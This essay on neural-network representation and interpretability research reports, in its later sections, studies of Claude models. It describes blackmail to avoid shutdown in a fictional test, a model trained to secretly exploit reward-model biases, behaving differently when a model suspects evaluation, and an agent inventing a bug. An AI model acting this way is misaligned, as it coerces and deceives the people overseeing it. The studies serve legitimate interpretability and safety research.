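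A word that never appeared in training is a harder case still. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gary Marcus argued that networks like Elman's fail with new vocabulary because they only associate instances and do not learn abstract rules. Training changes a weight in proportion to the activation of the unit it comes from. If every word has its own input unit, the unit for an unseen word stays at zero during training, so its weights never move from their random starting values. Steven Phillips replied that symbolic systems are no better off, because a rule about nouns cannot apply to a new word until something identifies the word as a noun.

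With distributed input, the pattern for a new name can resemble the patterns for familiar names, so the network can treat it like them, as Hinton and colleagues' network treated gorillas like chimpanzees. Chalmers's RAAM generalised poorly when he trained it on only a sample of the sentences, so he trained it on all 250. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes the poor generalisation mainly to his encoding of each word with a single unit, and reports 100 per cent generalisation on his original sentences with a different encoding.

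### Adding numbers by turning angles

A language model represents every token as a distributed pattern. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compares attention in these models to memory addressing in a conventional computer, because information at one position can direct the model to another. Researchers have traced several operations in trained models and tested them by intervention.

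Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two whole numbers below 100 in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the pattern for a number a was close to a combination of a itself and the values

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each period T gives a circle that repeats every T steps, and combining a circle with a straight line makes a helix. On the circle for T = 10, each step is a turn of 36 degrees, so adding angles gives the last digit of a sum, as in the clock algorithm for remainders. For 27 + 36, the angles are 252 and 216 degrees. They add up to 468 degrees, which is the same position as 108 degrees, the angle for 3. The circle for T = 100 and the straight line give the approximate size of the answer.

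Simply adding the two vectors would not add their angles. The sum of vectors at 252 and 216 degrees points to 234 degrees, halfway between them. To add the angles, a network has to multiply coordinates, since

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's pattern with the point on the fitted helix, discarding the rest of the pattern, and the replacement preserved much of the pattern's effect on the answer. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, attention brought the two numbers to the last position, feed-forward layers there produced a pattern close to the helix for the sum, and later layers turned that pattern into token scores. They could not isolate the step that combines the two angles, so the evidence that the model adds by rotation comes from the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward layers.

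Claude 3.5 Haiku handles the last digit differently. Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that it computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the rough size of the answer. Another has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which favours answers ending in 5. This is closer to a table of memorised cases than to a rotation. But the same feature was active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation by adding the volume number to the year the journal began. The model therefore reused the operation in text that did not look like arithmetic.

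### Swapping an intermediate answer

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". A model could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. It could also have learned a direct link from Dallas to Austin, because the two names often occur together.

To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder that replaces the feed-forward layers with interpretable latents. They found a group of latents for Texas between those for Dallas and those that promoted "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the latents that represent California in other prompts, the model answered "Sacramento". When they activated the latents for British Columbia instead, it answered "Victoria".

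The second step therefore takes a pattern for a region and the request for a capital as input, and its output depends on which region the pattern represents. A stored link from Dallas to Austin could not produce "Sacramento". But Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of such a link alongside the two-step path, so the correct answer alone would not have shown how the model reached it. The latents also come from an approximate copy of the model, and the interventions sometimes had to push them well beyond their normal levels.

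### Counting along a curve

Text often has a fixed line width. To predict where a line will break, a language model has to track how many characters the line already contains, although it receives tokens of different lengths and no character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

Early attention layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The model represents the total as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions of the residual stream, and the width of the earlier lines as a position on a similar curve. An attention head then rotates one curve relative to the other, so that the two positions match when the current line is a certain number of characters short of the limit. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a good estimate of the remaining space.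 The model combines this estimate with the length of the likely next word and predicts a line break if the word will not fit.

The curve matters because attention scores a match by taking the dot product of two vectors. If counts lay along a straight line through zero, the dot product of two counts would be greatest when both were large, not when they were equal. On a circle, it depends on the cosine of the angle between the two counts and is greatest when they are equal. With 100 counts spaced evenly around a circle, rotating one count by 18 degrees would make it best match the count five characters away. The model's curve is more complicated than a circle, but the same principle applies.

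When Gurnee and colleagues changed only the part of the pattern that held the character count, the model's predictions of line breaks changed accordingly. They also found that inserting the characters "@@" in the right place could disrupt the model's count. This sequence marks off line numbers in files that record changes to computer code, and attention heads that normally attend to the last line break attended to it. The resulting count misrepresents the length of the line, since the model still uses it as that length.

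### Rules that ignore what the tokens are

Addition, recall and counting operate on the value that a pattern represents. Fodor and Pylyshyn's rule, which infers P from P&Q, operates on form, whatever P is. Yukang Yang and colleagues looked for this kind of operation in language models in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models short sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed the rule ABA or ABB, and then an incomplete sequence made of other tokens. The correct continuation repeats the first token under ABA and the second under ABB, whatever the tokens are.

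They describe three stages. Heads in early layers mark each token as the first or second kind in its sequence, based on which tokens are the same. Heads in the middle layers use these marks to predict whether the first or second kind comes next. Later heads find the token with that mark and output it. Copying the output of the relevant heads between prompts with different rules pushed the model's answer towards the token required by the other rule. These marks act like variables. McCoy and colleagues' GPT-OSS edits, which moved a word to a new grammatical role, gave similar evidence for sentences.

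Fodor and Pylyshyn might see this as a network implementing a symbol system, in which case the dilemma still holds. But nobody built the mechanism in, and it exists alongside operations like the rotation of a curve, which have no obvious counterpart in a system that rearranges symbols. Chalmers argued in 1993 that even if networks handle structure symbolically, they do not necessarily implement a symbolic theory of the whole mind, because handling structure is only one part of what minds do. Griffiths and colleagues expect today's networks to fall somewhere between the two extremes, and note that there is no settled account of when one kind of system implements another.

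### Operations on content or on correlated vectors

The objection that all these operations work only on numbers, and that the content exists only in the researcher's description, applies in one sense to every machine. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that a symbol system behaves as it does because of the physical properties of its symbols, so the machine with the tape responds to the shape of "P&Q" and not to its meaning. Its operation is an inference because the changes of shape match valid steps between the things the shapes stand for.

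The same standard applies to a network. Let φ(x) be the pattern that represents x. An operation F on patterns carries out an operation g on what they represent if

F(φ(x)) = φ(g(x))

for a wide range of x. Exchanging the columns of the matrix meets this condition exactly when g exchanges subject and object. For addition there are two inputs, and F should turn the patterns for 27 and 36 into the pattern for 63.

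If a pattern correlates with x but the network does not use it, replacing φ(x) with φ(y) will have no effect. If the network has memorised particular cases, the replacement may work for those and fail for others. In the two-step example, the answer changed to the correct one for the new content, and this held for more than one region. This result shows more than correlation. It also meets the requirement of Ramsey's job description, because calling the pattern a representation of Texas lets one predict the effect of replacing it.

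The replacement experiment does not settle whether the Texas latents stand for the state or for a looser set of things associated with it, since either would lead to "Austin". Repeating the replacement with different questions would help to decide. If the latents stand for the state, replacing Texas with California should also change the model's answers about the largest city, the governor and the neighbouring states. The arithmetic evidence shows that the helix affects the answer and that the layers' output resembles the helix for the sum, but how the network gets from one helix to the other is still unknown.

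### Where systematic generalisation fails

Giving a network perfectly systematic training data does not make it generalise systematically. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks learned what "jump" means on its own and how to combine other verbs with words like "twice", but they correctly translated only about 1 per cent of new commands containing "jump". Griffiths and colleagues report that newer architectures alone did not solve the problem. Meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks that each require combining familiar items in new ways, helps much more. In 2023 Lake and Baroni used it to train a small network that combined new words about as well as people did and made similar mistakes. That network still failed on sentences with more complex structures than those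 it was trained on.

Large language models do far better than the early networks in ordinary use. Griffiths and colleagues report that even in text by GPT-2, about 67 per cent of the sentences had a syntactic structure found in no training sentence. Models generally follow the rules of grammar in such sentences. But changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can still change how a model responds to a dangerous request. World knowledge also interferes with a model's judgement of whether an argument is logically valid. It interferes with people's judgement in the same way, so a failure of systematicity does not by itself show that a system lacks structured representations.

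Some of the clearest failures concern facts stored in the weights. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) describes models trained on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*." The models could then say who Uriah Hawthorne is but not who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When such a statement was in the prompt, models could reverse it easily. The failure therefore depends on whether the information is in the weights or in the prompt. Attention can look up a fact in the prompt from either name, but a memory keyed by one name is not also keyed by the other. This resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's case of a mind that can think aRb but not bRa, except that the models can represent both statements and fail only to recall one.

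Two-step recall has similar limits. Mikita Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models on invented facts, so the original training data could not directly link the first and last items. When the models had to answer immediately, they failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one from their original training. A likely reason is that the model finds the intermediate answer too late to look up the second fact, which may be stored only in earlier layers. Eden Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested this explanation by copying a pattern from a later layer back into an earlier one. In up to 66 per cent of the cases that a model had got wrong, at least one such copy led to the right answer.

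The models in Balesni and colleagues' experiments could combine two invented facts if they wrote out the intermediate answer first. Each word a model writes goes back into the first layer as a token, so every layer can use it for the second step.

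## How represented information is output and reported

When a model writes out an intermediate answer, it turns part of an activation pattern into a token. Patterns can affect a model's output in several ways, and each needs different evidence. In the two-step recall of "Austin", a pattern for Texas shapes the answer although the word "Texas" never appears. If someone then asks which state the model had in mind, the model may put the pattern's content into words and answer "Texas". It may also make a claim about the pattern itself, such as that it was thinking of Texas before it answered. A correct answer does not establish that claim, because the model could infer Texas from the text.

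### From the last pattern to a token

The output layer of a language model is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, called the unembedding matrix W_U. The model rescales the last layer's vector and takes its dot product with each row. If h is the rescaled vector and u_t is the row for token t, the token's score, or logit, is

z_t = u_t · h.

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

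p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s).

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with the rows (2, 0) for "Paris", (1, 1) for "Rome" and (0, 2) for "Berlin". If h is (1.5, 0.5), the scores are 3, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2, so the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding (1, 1) to h raises every score by 2 and leaves the probabilities unchanged, while adding (−0.5, 0.5) makes all three tokens equally likely. Even the last pattern can therefore contain information that has no effect on the next token. With tens of thousands of rows, a real model has few directions, if any, that leave the probabilities exactly unchanged, but many that change them only slightly.

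The output text also carries far less information than the activation pattern that produces it. GPT-2 computes each token from a pattern of 768 numbers, but a token from its vocabulary of 50,257 conveys at most 15.6 bits.

### The logit lens

Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, a researcher can apply the output step to the vector from an earlier layer and see which tokens score highest. This method, called the logit lens, assumes that the earlier layer uses the same coordinates as the last one, so that a direction that stands for "Paris" at the output layer also does so halfway through the model.

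Suppose instead that an earlier layer uses the two coordinates in the opposite order, and that later layers swap them. The earlier pattern (0.5, 1.5) then becomes (1.5, 0.5), and the model gives "Paris" the highest probability. But the logit lens, applied to the earlier pattern, produces scores of 1, 2 and 3, and so gives "Berlin" a probability of 67 per cent. A confident reading can therefore be wrong, and a layer may contain something of interest even when its reading is unintelligible.

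A variant called the tuned lens trains a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output. This corrects for the change of coordinates, but it also trains the map to predict the final answer regardless of what the layer represents. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that when a model reaches an answer through an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to output the answer instead of the step.

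### Finding what a model is disposed to say

Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens, measures what later layers do with a small change to an earlier pattern. For each layer l they compute the matrix

J_l = E[∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)].

Here h_(l,t) is the vector at layer l and position t, and h_(final,t′) is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. Each entry of J_l measures how much one number in the final vector changes when one number in the earlier vector changes slightly, averaged over positions and 1,000 texts. In the three-city example, J_l would swap the two coordinates. Multiplying a pattern by J_l and then applying the output step gives a ranked list of tokens.

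The averaging is meant to separate a pattern's general effect on the model's output from its effect in a particular context. In a question about legs, a pattern for "spider" makes the model more likely to answer "8". Across many texts, the pattern's most consistent effect should be to make the model more likely to say "spider" at some point.

The lens assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the patterns formed by adding up a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

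In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. They measured how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions the pattern contained, then swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The model then answered "Rugby". This is not very surprising, since the method selects directions by their effect on output tokens.

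In a harder test, the researchers checked whether other parts of a concept's representation would work just as well. For each concept, they recorded the model's activation pattern when a user asked about it and subtracted the average pattern for 100 other concepts. Only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance in the resulting vector lay in the J-space. Swapping this part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest, scaled to the same size, did so in 5 per cent, and in none when the researchers also held the relevant J-space directions at their original values.

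### Unspoken concepts

The method's construction does not guarantee that these directions also matter for concepts the model does not later mention. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal. "Spider" appeared in the lens at middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

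Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers. Both swaps should work at the same depth if the "spider" direction simply contains some of the direction for "8". The model can also use the same direction for different purposes, since swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Over a wider set of countries, months, animals and numbers, however, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

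Another experiment distinguishes information that shapes the output from information the model can report. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

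An experiment on line breaks gave a similar result. When the model continued a passage with a fixed line width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not affect where the model broke lines. So a network can use a quantity without representing it in a form it can report, and asking about the quantity can make the network represent it in that form.

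Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. The strongest version of this intervention reduced performance on two-step recall to nearly zero but hardly affected multiple-choice answering or sentiment classification. Performance on math problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, as one would expect if the text replaced some of what the model otherwise had to hold internally.

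The researchers also used training to study the link between speech and behaviour. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only to produce reflections based on ethical principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise the progress of a software agent that had failed to find a bug and invented one. Training lowered the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score. In a second test, which measured deception in role-play, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement and also made the original model more deceptive.

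### What lies outside the J-space

The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activation patterns. Its share of the variance can differ from its share of the information. For example, if one number in a pattern is always 10 or −10 and another is always 1 or −1, the first accounts for 99 per cent of their combined variance, although each may convey one bit.

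The lens may also miss information that a model could output. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its readings make little sense in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the model or a flaw in the lens causes this. The lens also does not solve the binding problem, because a list of active tokens such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them.

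The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, the idea that information in the brain becomes conscious when many specialised processes can access it. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space does several things such a workspace is supposed to do. They take no position on whether models have experiences, and point out that the brain's workspace depends on recurrent loops, which a single pass through a transformer lacks.

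### Describing a pattern in sentences

*LatentQA* introduced a more expressive probe, a language model trained to answer open-ended questions about activation patterns. To train this probe, researchers need patterns for which they already know the answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by using two copies of the model under study.

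One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation pattern h in place of a token's embedding and writes four or five short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads the description and outputs an estimate ĥ of the original pattern. Training reduces the average value of

‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to small reconstruction errors.

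This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about the pattern, so the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its initial way of writing. The reconstruction score, which is the share of the variance in the patterns that the two copies reproduce, was about 30 to 40 per cent after the initial training and 60 to 80 per cent in the finished autoencoders.

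The descriptions helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. When it answered one prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to look for, and find, faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

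The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention. Statements were more reliable when they were about a text's general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring positions.

### Whether a good reconstruction makes a true description

Anthropic judges an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this standard tests whether a description identifies a pattern, not whether the description is true of the pattern.

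Suppose a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the vector from the mention of the words alone. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstructed vector. The score therefore does not test the claim about what the state does, which is the claim that matters most to an interpreter.

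When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages of a description, paraphrased them or translated them into French, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the descriptions don't rely on a private code. It doesn't show that they are true, because paraphrasing a false description can also leave the reconstruction nearly as good.

They also deleted individual statements and found that removing a true one harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, although the effect was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that all these statements were about the input text, so the test did not cover claims about what the model was doing. They add that false statements related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the pattern rather than truth. If reconstruction did penalise falsehood, more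 training should also have reduced the rate of false statements, but it stayed roughly flat.

The strongest checks involve editing a description of the model's activations and seeing whether its output changes to match. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions at the end of that line suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout a description, reconstructed an activation pattern from each version, and added the difference between the two patterns to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house".

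This edit contained the word that the model then wrote, so it might only have made that word more likely. Another edit avoids this problem because it does not name any number. A system prompt told the model that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and made the corresponding change to the model's activations, odd answers became much more common, as the edit's meaning implied.

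Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection but deny that it shows the state is a belief about the reward, since a representation of the instructions might respond in the same way. They also note that the evidence comes from changing the model's activations and observing its output, which is a different test from the reconstruction score. That seems right, but it also limits their objection, because a description is a hypothesis about a pattern. When an edit yields a distinct prediction, researchers can test the description much as they test the label of a sparse autoencoder's latent.

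Such a test is harder to find for a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found more signs of this suspicion in descriptions from test transcripts than in those from ordinary use, and fewer when they made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld answer that a state that registered only how artificial a prompt was would change in the same way. This is a form of the disjunction problem, and more comparisons of the same kind will not solve it.

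Gurnee and colleagues provide evidence about the effects of such a state from a fictional scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. When they removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", the model said that the scenario was a test 3 per cent of the time, down from 71 per cent. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Something that these directions encode therefore helps to restrain the model, but it could equally be "this is artificial" or "I am being tested".

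In another check, researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden aim they already knew. Others had trained it to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Some descriptions referred to "known reward model biases", and an automated investigator could use them to identify the hidden aim without access to the training data. The descriptions therefore supported a correct claim about what the model was doing, but Šekrst and Geld note that for an ordinary model there is no known answer to check against.

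### Asking a model about an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Jack Lindsey, 2025) tested whether a model can describe patterns in its own activations, whereas with an autoencoder a second model describes them. Lindsey told Claude models that he might inject a thought into their activations, and in some trials he added a vector for a concept. In every trial he asked whether they noticed anything and what it was about. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of injection trials at the most effective layer and strength, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

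At these rates, only claims of detection are informative. If half the trials contained an injection and there were no false alarms, every claim of detection would be correct, but after a denial there would still be a 44 per cent chance that an injection had taken place. In successful trials, the model produced a claim of detection before it had written the concept's name, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

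Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment to test only whether the model could identify the content of an injected thought. They began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model complete it. When they injected the direction for "lightning" while the model was reading the prompt, the model named lightning at the appropriate point in its reply and not before. Their results also suggest that the content reaches the report through attention heads that specialise in copying J-space patterns between positions. Disabling the top 1 per cent of these heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it.

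With no injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", a word that had already appeared in the lens while the model was processing the prompt. So its report matched the content of its state, even though the claim that somebody had put the content there was false.

### Whether accurate reports show introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in a strong sense requires more than an accurate report. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not explain, which they call privileged access. It must also come from a second-order representation, one that represents something about another representation.

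Some earlier experiments do not meet the first requirement. Li Ji-An and colleagues divided a model's hidden states into two groups along a chosen direction, then showed the model labelled examples and asked it to predict the group for new sentences. The model did better than chance, but Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier using only the input embeddings did as well or better. When they used an arbitrary direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level achieved by always choosing the more common label.

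They found a similar shortcut in a test of whether models can report conflicts between what they have learned and what a prompt tells them. On a version with three possible labels, Gemma-3-27B had scored 48 per cent. A classifier that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 57 per cent. A test that a classifier can pass from the input alone cannot establish privileged access, though this result does not prove that the models used the same shortcut.

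Injection experiments do require privileged access, because the injected vector is not in the input, but they leave open what the model detects. In Lindsey's study, "someone has altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two with a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt alone pushes the model towards a concept and nobody alters its activations directly. Four open-weight models frequently mistook these trials for injections, even after being instructed to tell them apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect that something is odd, not that someone has intervened. They could not test the Claude models in Lindsey's study, which might do better.

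Even a model that passed this test might not represent its own states. Singh and colleagues imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length. The message could be very accurate, but the alteration would cause it directly, without the program representing the alteration. For the same reason, a model doesn't represent its hidden states just because it uses them to classify the sentiment of a review. The difference resembles Ramsey's contrast between a representation and a relay, applied here to a model's own states.

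Singh and colleagues also discuss experiments with better controls. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give features randomly chosen weights, which the models could then report accurately. The models could not have inferred these weights from the input, but they may have been recalling stored facts about themselves instead of inspecting a current state. Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than another model with the same information. It may have done this by running through what it would do, which requires no representation of its own states.

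One result of Gurnee and colleagues may point to such a representation. They told a model not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The concept nearly always appeared in the lens anyway. In the version of the model trained as an assistant, words beginning with "fail" also appeared there in 93 per cent of trials and "damn" in 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 30 per cent in the version before that training. Neither kind of word appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model registering its own failure, but the instruction alone may produce the words, whether or not the model fails to follow it. To find out, researchers would need prompts with which the model sometimes succeeds, so they could check whether the words appear only when it fails.

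## What can be concluded about a learned internal state

Simpler claims than the claim that a model registers its own failure can also be doubted. For example, a researcher might claim that a layer represents whether a statement is true. Several methods can test this claim, but each can give a positive result when the claim is wrong.

In an invented example, a language model is given a statement such as "Paris is in France", followed by "Is this true?", and always answers correctly. A researcher examines three units at the last token of the statement. Let g be 1 for statements about places and −1 for statements about animals, and let t be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The first unit's activation is 3g, the second's is x = t, and the third's is y = 0. The model answers "yes" if m + y is positive, where m equals t and comes from a separate route that bypasses these units. Nothing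 later in the model depends on x. The layer therefore contains the truth value in x, but the model does not use x to answer.

### Probes and control tasks

According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in model activations. A probe's score is its accuracy at predicting a property from the activation patterns of new inputs. A high score for a truth probe is evidence that the patterns carry information about truth and, if the probe is linear, that a single later unit could extract it. In the invented layer, a probe that reads x is always right.

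A high score can also come from what the probe itself has learned. The pattern at "France" probably contains some trace of both "Paris" and "France". With enough labelled statements, a large probe could learn which cities belong to which countries and judge statements correctly even if the network never compared the two names. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. The researcher gives each item a random label, which a probe can only memorise, and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. Suppose a large probe scores 95 per cent on truth and 90 per cent on random labels, while a linear probe scores 93 and 55. The linear probe provides better evidence about the layer, because its success depends less on memorising. Testing the probe on cities missing from its training data also helps, since the labels could not have taught it where those cities are.

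In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) list several proposed remedies, including control tasks and reporting how accuracy changes with the complexity of the probe. They add that researchers never settled how complex a probe should be.

Control tasks do not help if the layer encodes something that is only correlated with truth. True statements appear more often in text than false ones, so a probe might detect whether a statement is widely repeated rather than whether it is true. The test needs to include popular misconceptions and obscure truths to separate the two. Passing this test shows only that the information is available. The network may not use it, as with the unused x.

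### Similarity analysis

Townsend's comparison of distances between patterns is a form of representational similarity analysis. This method correlates the distances in one network with those from another network, a brain, or a hypothesis. A high correlation is evidence that the two arrange the inputs similarly overall.

Suppose there are four statements, one true and one false about places, and one true and one false about animals. In the invented layer, two statements are 2 apart if they differ only in truth, 6 apart if they differ only in topic, and about 6.3 apart if they differ in both. Over the six pairs, these distances correlate at almost 1 with differences in topic and at −0.44 with differences in truth. Truth can be read from x without error, but the correlations suggest that the layer does not represent it at all, because topic accounts for 90 per cent of the variance and so dominates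 the distances.

Comparisons between networks can also be misleading. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared two small language models using centered kernel alignment, a common similarity score from 0 to 1. In the middle layers, the trained models scored about 0.01, while untrained versions with random weights scored about 0.8. By this measure, training had removed nearly all the similarity. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few dimensions with very large activations. A different score, based only on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours, was higher for the trained models (0.18 to 0.30) than for the untrained ones (0.05 to 0.06), as expected.

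### Features that take up little of the variance

Unequal shares of variance also arise in trained networks. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify two independent features of a list of on-off inputs. One feature was easy, because a weighted sum of the inputs could compute it, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network learned to classify both perfectly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent. The last step for both was a linear classification, so the difference in variance did not reflect a difference in how well the network computed the features or how it used them.

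The directions of greatest variance separated the inputs by the easy feature and showed almost nothing of the hard one. Looking at single units did not help much, because more units encoded the easy feature than the hard one, and most of those that carried information about the hard feature still varied more with the easy one.

Similarity analysis was equally skewed toward easy features. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks that had learned the same set of hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks that had learned easier tasks from the same inputs.

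This is partly because networks learn easy features first. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. Another cause is that networks can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. To detect whether two on-off inputs a and b differ, one network might have hidden units that compute ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), which give the same pattern when both inputs are off as when both are on. Another might compute a + b and ReLU(a + b − 1), which distinguish those two cases but give the same pattern whichever single input is on. Both networks can get the right answer, but no transformation turns the patterns of one into those of the other, because each discards information the other keeps.

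These were small networks on artificial tasks, although Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and image networks. If easy features dominate every model's activations, two models may look alike because both have learned those features, even if they otherwise compute different things. Lampinen and colleagues also allow that real constraints on learning may drive models towards the same solutions.

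Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted, shows that a pattern's appearance can reveal little about its role. One simple code replaces each whole number with the remainder of its cube after division by 33. Then 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying 8 by 31 gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17, and 17 is the code for 8, the product of 2 and 4. Anyone can multiply in this code without decoding it, but the codes do not preserve which number is larger. More elaborate schemes allow any computation, but they are too slow for most uses, which suggests one reason why networks might tend to use simpler formats. Still, a system can compute reliably with information that no simple probe could find.

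### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers have to change a state to learn whether a model uses it. In ablation, they remove the state, for example by setting it to zero or to its average, and measure how much performance falls. If the model then judges statements less accurately, that is evidence that it needed something they removed. In the invented model, setting all three units to zero changes none of the answers, which correctly suggests that the model does not depend on those units.

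Ablation can overstate or understate a state's role. Later layers may never normally receive a value of zero, so performance may fall because the input is unusual rather than because information is missing. Later parts of a language model can also compensate for a missing component, so a harmless ablation does not prove that the state was unused. It is useful to check that ablating the state reduces performance more than removing random directions from the same layer, and that it impairs judgements of truth more than unrelated tasks.

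If activation patching changes the answer, the copied pattern contains something that differs between the prompts and affects the answer. This could be the country named rather than the truth value, since "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" differ in both, and the model might compare city and country only in a later layer. There would be stronger evidence for truth value if a pattern from any false statement on any topic had the same effect. In the invented model, patching the three units has no effect, because y is 0 in both prompts.

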